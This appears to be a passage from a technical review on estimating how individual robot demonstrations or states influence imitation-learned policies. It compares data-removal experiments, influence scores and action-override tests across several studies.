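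*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports another comparison, from six tasks on real robots. Dropping a third of the demonstrations at random lowered average success from 60.0% to 50.0%, while dropping a third chosen by estimated influence raised it to 68.0%. Each policy had 150 trials, so the 10-point fall could be due to chance, but the 18-point gap between the two selections is much harder to explain by chance. The robots in Zhang and Kashima's test repeat the same gait, which may be why removing 40% of their training data at random did no harm.

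Agia and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the influences of individual demonstrations ignores interactions between them. Two nearly identical demonstrations both score close to zero because each makes the other redundant, like the two keys when the door needs only one. Influence scores can therefore miss the gap left by removing a whole group of similar states.

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes many examples at once. It trains policies on random subsets of the data and uses regression to give each example a score, so that the sum of the scores in a subset predicts the performance of a policy trained on it. This resembles the random mutations in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, with training examples in place of decisions. For larger policies, the method replaces the repeated training with a calculation based on gradients.

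### Single steps or whole demonstrations

Dass and colleagues found that scores for individual examples are often noisy because training uses each one only a few times, so they score groups of consecutive steps or whole demonstrations instead. This noise is a reason for caution about any fine-grained ranking of states by their value to a learner.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, also found a problem with selecting single steps: keeping the state-action pairs with the highest influence included too many grasping moments and left out reaching movements and some alternative ways of doing the task. The missing reaching movements fit the results for states near the object, where a selection also left out the approach to it. Selecting whole demonstrations by their average score produced more successful policies on a real robot that picks up bananas.

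Zhang and colleagues' gains from removing single steps are consistent with this. They removed at most 30% of the data and targeted poor or repeated steps, so they probably kept most of the useful coverage. They also found that whether it is better to remove single steps or whole demonstrations depends on the dataset. A method that removes whole demonstrations was competitive on RoboMimic, where each person's recordings have a fairly consistent quality, but did 19.2 points worse than theirs on the mixture of robot behaviour and human corrections.

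Even when a score correctly identifies bad demonstrations, using it to filter the training data may not produce a good policy. Bedi built a dataset of 80 recordings in which a robot arm moves a bowl, and in 64 of them the arm drops it early. He used each of seven scores to discard the worst quarter of the recordings, then trained on the rest. The score that best separated good recordings from bad ones led to a success rate of 13.3%, while a less accurate one led to 90.0%. Training on all 80 gave 3.3%. The 90.0% is surprising because only 16 recordings were good, so at least 44 of the 60 kept were bad. The experiment covered only one task and one type of fault, so it is weak evidence about how often an accurate score leads to a poor policy.

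Exact retraining is still possible if the analyst removes a few large groups. *D'BEAST* (2026) describes work by Deshmukh and colleagues, who retrained an agent several times, each time leaving out one cluster of similar recordings. *D'BEAST* itself replays a fixed training log and can remove either an experience's whole update or only the penalty attached to that experience. Removing only the penalty tests its effect while keeping the state in the data.

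### What a learner needs and what an agent depends on

The removal test measures how well a new agent can learn without certain states. A trained agent may depend on its decisions in different states. Suppose the safe action on the bridge in the corridor map is "forward", the same action the demonstrations show in the corridor. An agent trained without examples of the bridge would probably go forward there anyway and collect the full 10. The removal test would then give the bridge a score of zero, although a single random action there loses 5.

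The reverse happens when a robot reaches for an object. One wrong movement does little harm because the trained policy corrects it, so an override test gives each state in the reach a low score. A policy trained without the reaching movement hasn't learned to make these corrections and may go wrong at every step. A retrained agent can also find a substitute for what the analyst removed, as in the image experiments by Hooker and colleagues.

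The cloned agent also never uses the reward function that Zhang and Kashima trained, so its return is no evidence that the function depends on the top-ranked states.

To test whether the removed states are decisive, an analyst can train one agent on the full data and override its actions in those states. If removing the states from the data lowers the return a lot but overriding the actions hardly changes it, the likely cause is lost coverage. If both lower the return more than they do for randomly chosen groups of similar states, the evidence that the decisions themselves matter is much stronger.
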